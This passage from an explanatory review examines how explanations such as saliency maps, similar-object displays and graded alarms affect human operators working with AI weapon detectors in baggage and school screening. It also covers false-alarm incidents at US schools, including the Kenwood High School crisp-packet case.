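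In *Some cues are more equal than others*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues found that explaining in general terms why a detector fails did not help its users. In their experiment, 120 psychology students looked for guns and knives in X-ray images with the help of an imperfect detector. Half of the students first read that the detector might mistake a harmless object for a prohibited one because the two looked alike. These students took longer to respond but were no better at detecting the items. However, they read the explanation before the task, and it did not refer to any particular alarm.

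### Explanations when the detector is wrong

In *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of individual results. They recruited American adults online, not professional screeners, and analysed data from 280 of them. Each person checked 39 baggage X-rays with a detector that looked for guns, knives and tools. They could accept its result, give their own answer or open the bag, which revealed the correct answer but took ten seconds.

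The researchers scripted the detector's errors so that it was right about the first 12 images, wrong about the next 3 and right about the last 24. Some participants saw a saliency map for each detected object, some saw two similar objects from the training data, and some saw no explanation.

To test whether explanations helped, the researchers compared people who saw an explanation for every image with people who saw none, 121 in total. Accuracy did not differ significantly between them, but those who saw similar objects agreed with the detector more often than the others.

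During the three errors, people with saliency maps agreed with the wrong results less often and gave more correct answers than people with similar objects. This comparison includes only people who had viewed explanations both before and after the errors. The odds of a correct answer were about four times as high with maps. For example, if 90% of people with maps had answered correctly, about 70% of people with similar objects would have done so.

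Wang and colleagues suggest that the maps showed people where the detector's attention was misplaced. The similar objects, by contrast, all came from the class the detector had named, so a false "gun" appeared beside two real guns. This may have made the mistake look reasonable. Prototype-based explanations could have the same effect, even if nobody has manipulated the prototypes.

Maps did better than similar objects, but this does not prove that they are better than no explanation. In the comparison that included people without explanations, the effect of explanation type on agreement did not change significantly during the errors.

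Explanations were least useful when the detector missed something. It had no object to highlight, so participants could get only a message saying that it had found nothing resembling a prohibited item. A hiding attack would produce the same message. Participants who could choose whether to see an explanation asked for one much less often after a miss than after a false alarm. By the end, those who had experienced misses also rated the detector as less harmful than those who had experienced false alarms did, although a missed weapon is the more dangerous error.

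The errors were also easier to notice than many real ones. In a pilot study, people working without a detector were right 91.3% of the time, and the researchers chose easy images for the three errors. They excluded one participant who agreed with the detector on all three because they took this as a sign of poor understanding or attention, but someone who relied completely on the detector would also have agreed each time.

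How often people saw explanations affected their trust but not their accuracy. Those who received explanations only on request reported more confidence and trust in the detector than those who saw one every time. A security company that measured only trust could therefore conclude that its explanations worked even if they had not improved operators' decisions.

### Plain and graded alarms

A detector can also show the operator in simple terms how confident it is. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, a study of subway security, Zhou (2026) compared two kinds of alarm. A plain alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe", and a graded one added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain results. Participants had nine seconds to check each image.

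Zhou measured performance by sensitivity, written *d*′, which rises when people find more targets or raise fewer false alarms:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. A system that finds 90% of targets and raises false alarms on 10% of harmless images has a sensitivity of 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56.

With such a system, participants who saw graded alarms averaged only 1.87, worse than the system alone. With plain alarms, participants did about 11% better than the system. Results for the two formats did not differ significantly when the system was right 70% or 80% of the time. Extra information about a detector's certainty may therefore make a good detector less useful, perhaps by encouraging people to second-guess it.

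This is weak evidence. Zhou recruited 21 graduate students and obtained valid data from 18, six for each level of reliability, so a few unusual participants could have produced the pattern. The paper explains only one of the three exclusions.

The students also tried a version of alarm-only review in which the system hid every image it classified as safe. Those working with the 70% system found this unacceptable, while those with the 90% system gave it the highest trust ratings of the three formats, although most of the differences were not statistically significant. The 90% system would still hide three of every 30 prohibited items. If real operators react similarly, they may be most willing to stop searching images themselves when a detector has performed well, even though past performance is weak evidence of how it would perform under attack.

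### When saliency maps help

The results for baggage fit a wider pattern. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 studies of how saliency maps affected people's performance on image classification and related tasks. Of the 47 studies that compared having a map with having no explanation, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. These numbers add up to more than 47 because one study could find a benefit in one condition and harm in another. The counts don't show how large the effects were.

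How useful maps were depended heavily on the task, and they helped most when people had to judge the model, as an engineer does. They helped people notice that a classifier relied on something irrelevant in the training images, and made people less likely to recommend a biased model. The volunteers who picked the better detector from D-RISE's maps were also judging a model. But some AI developers using maps stopped looking for further faults after a few examples had revealed an apparent problem.

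Maps helped people much less when they had to judge the image, as a security operator does. Müller found no convincing evidence that maps improved ordinary image classification, whether the images were easy or difficult. Medical specialists usually did no better with maps than with no explanation, and maps did not make experts more accurate at classifying sonar images of mines.

In one medical study, explanation maps helped doctors recognise a disease that was present but also led them to diagnose it in healthy patients. A similar effect at an airport would lead operators to wrongly flag many bags, because nearly every bag is harmless.

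In tasks about the image, maps helped only when the model was right, but operators who are there to catch the model's mistakes need help when it is wrong. Müller found that people tend to infer that a model is correct when a map highlights informative parts of the image. They may then agree with its mistakes. In one experiment, well-placed maps led people to agree with the model whether or not it was right.

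Müller reports that automated measures of faithfulness typically disagree with the results of experiments on people. The insertion and deletion scores described earlier may help a developer choose a method that reflects the detector's computation, but a better score does not guarantee that the map will help an operator catch more weapons.

Müller attributes much of the variation to how well a map fits the task. A map can help people who do not know where to look, but it does not identify the shape it highlights. A detector's bounding box already shows the operator where to look, so a heat map may add little. Maps worked better when researchers combined them with information about what the model had recognised, such as similar images or scores for named concepts. Maps also helped novices learn to distinguish similar categories, and the benefit remained in later tests. Security organisations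 might therefore benefit more from using maps in training than during a shift.

Müller's review excluded studies of target detection, the task closest to searching for a weapon, because they had not separated the effect of the heat map from that of the AI's assistance. Older research on visual inspection shows that correct markings help people find targets and wrong ones hinder them, as happened with the knives, but it does not show what a heat map adds to a box.

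Müller's search ended in February 2024, and a later experiment also found no benefit. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching*, Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025) used a search engine that helps investigators of human trafficking identify hotel rooms from photographs. They recruited 54 people on a college campus and gave half the option of viewing a heat map of the similarities between two pictures. The maps did not affect participants' accuracy or confidence.

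The researchers analysed only 45 participants, 26 without the heat maps and 19 with them, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. They excluded seven people who could have viewed the maps but never did. This makes sense for measuring the effect of looking at a map, but the results don't account for operators at a security company who may ignore the explanations.

In one of the study's examples, the system rated two hotel rooms as similar because each had a decorative strip of cloth across the bed, which the map highlighted. On closer inspection, the stripes were different, and so were the lamps outside the highlighted area. The map could help a user reject the match if they checked what it highlighted, but it would mislead a user who took it as proof that the rooms matched.

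### Trained operators and attacked images

None of the studies described here tested trained security operators on attacked images with explanations. The professional screeners dealt with simulated errors and saw no explanation beyond a red frame. Participants in the baggage study by Wang and colleagues saw explanations, but they were not screeners and the images had not been attacked. The sonar experts were trained and saw explanations, but Müller does not mention attacks in that study.

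Müller describes two experiments with attacked images. In one, saliency maps made people without special training less accurate at distinguishing very similar categories. In the other, maps helped people predict the model's wrong answers, and helped more with attacked images than with ordinary errors. The results are compatible because participants judged the image in the first experiment and the model in the second.

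To fill the gap, researchers could randomly assign trained screeners to see the detector's boxes alone, boxes with faithful heat maps, or boxes with heat maps that an attacker had manipulated. Each screener would inspect clean and attacked versions of comparable bags, but never the same bag twice. The group with only boxes is needed to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the detection.

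Researchers would also have to decide how often threats appear. In the experiment on miscues, 24% of bags contained a prohibited item, far more than at an airport, even counting the test images projected there. Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm when targets are rarer. A test with a realistic threat rate would need many more images per screener, or many more screeners.

### False alarms in schools

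Laboratory experiments usually end when the participant gives an answer, but the response to a real alarm can still go wrong after the operator has judged it. Three cases from American schools, none of which involved an attack, show failures at different points.

In Baltimore, the problem was the number of alarms. Parker and Pryce report in *Baltimore calls for more AI oversight after county student falsely detained* that the city's school system signed a $5.5 million deal with Evolv, while neighbouring Baltimore County signed one for $2.6 million with Omnilert. Evolv's walk-through scanners reportedly flagged about 30% of 14,000 daily entries to the city's schools. If that is right, staff had about 4,200 alarms a day to resolve. Even if four of them involved weapons, only one alarm in 1,050 would be genuine. Spending even 30 seconds on each alarm would take 35 hours of staff time a day across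 the schools. Walk-through scanners are not camera-based object detectors, so the case illustrates alarm fatigue rather than a failure to recognise objects in images.

In Florida, a detector reportedly mistook a student's clarinet for a gun, and the human reviewers forwarded the alert without catching the mistake. A heat map might not have helped them, because one that highlighted a long, dark tube would have fit either object. A second camera angle or a few more seconds of video could have given them more information.

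In the Kenwood High School case mentioned earlier, Omnilert's software misidentified a student's crisp packet as a gun one evening in October 2025. According to the timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools, two school safety officials and a school-safety specialist from the county police reviewed the alert and correctly cancelled it.

When the principal later reported the alert, the school's police officer called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first patrol arrived 19 minutes after the alert. Its officers were responding to a report of a "suspicious person with a weapon", even though three people had dismissed the alert.

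Four students later sued the school system, the police, the principal and Omnilert's maker, among others. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises their complaint, which alleges that eight officers ran towards the students, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four. The students also allege that the officers had not seen the cancellation.

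Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the incident. The school district said the report affirmed the findings of the district's internal review, according to The Baltimore Banner. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general rejected the claim that the system had shown racial bias against the student, who is Black.

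School officials said at the time that Omnilert had worked as intended, but about a week later the district announced retraining. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that "when something really, really bad happens, you have multiple failure points." A clearer explanation of the detection would not have improved the reviewers' decision at Kenwood, because the failure came afterwards, in what people told one another about the alert.
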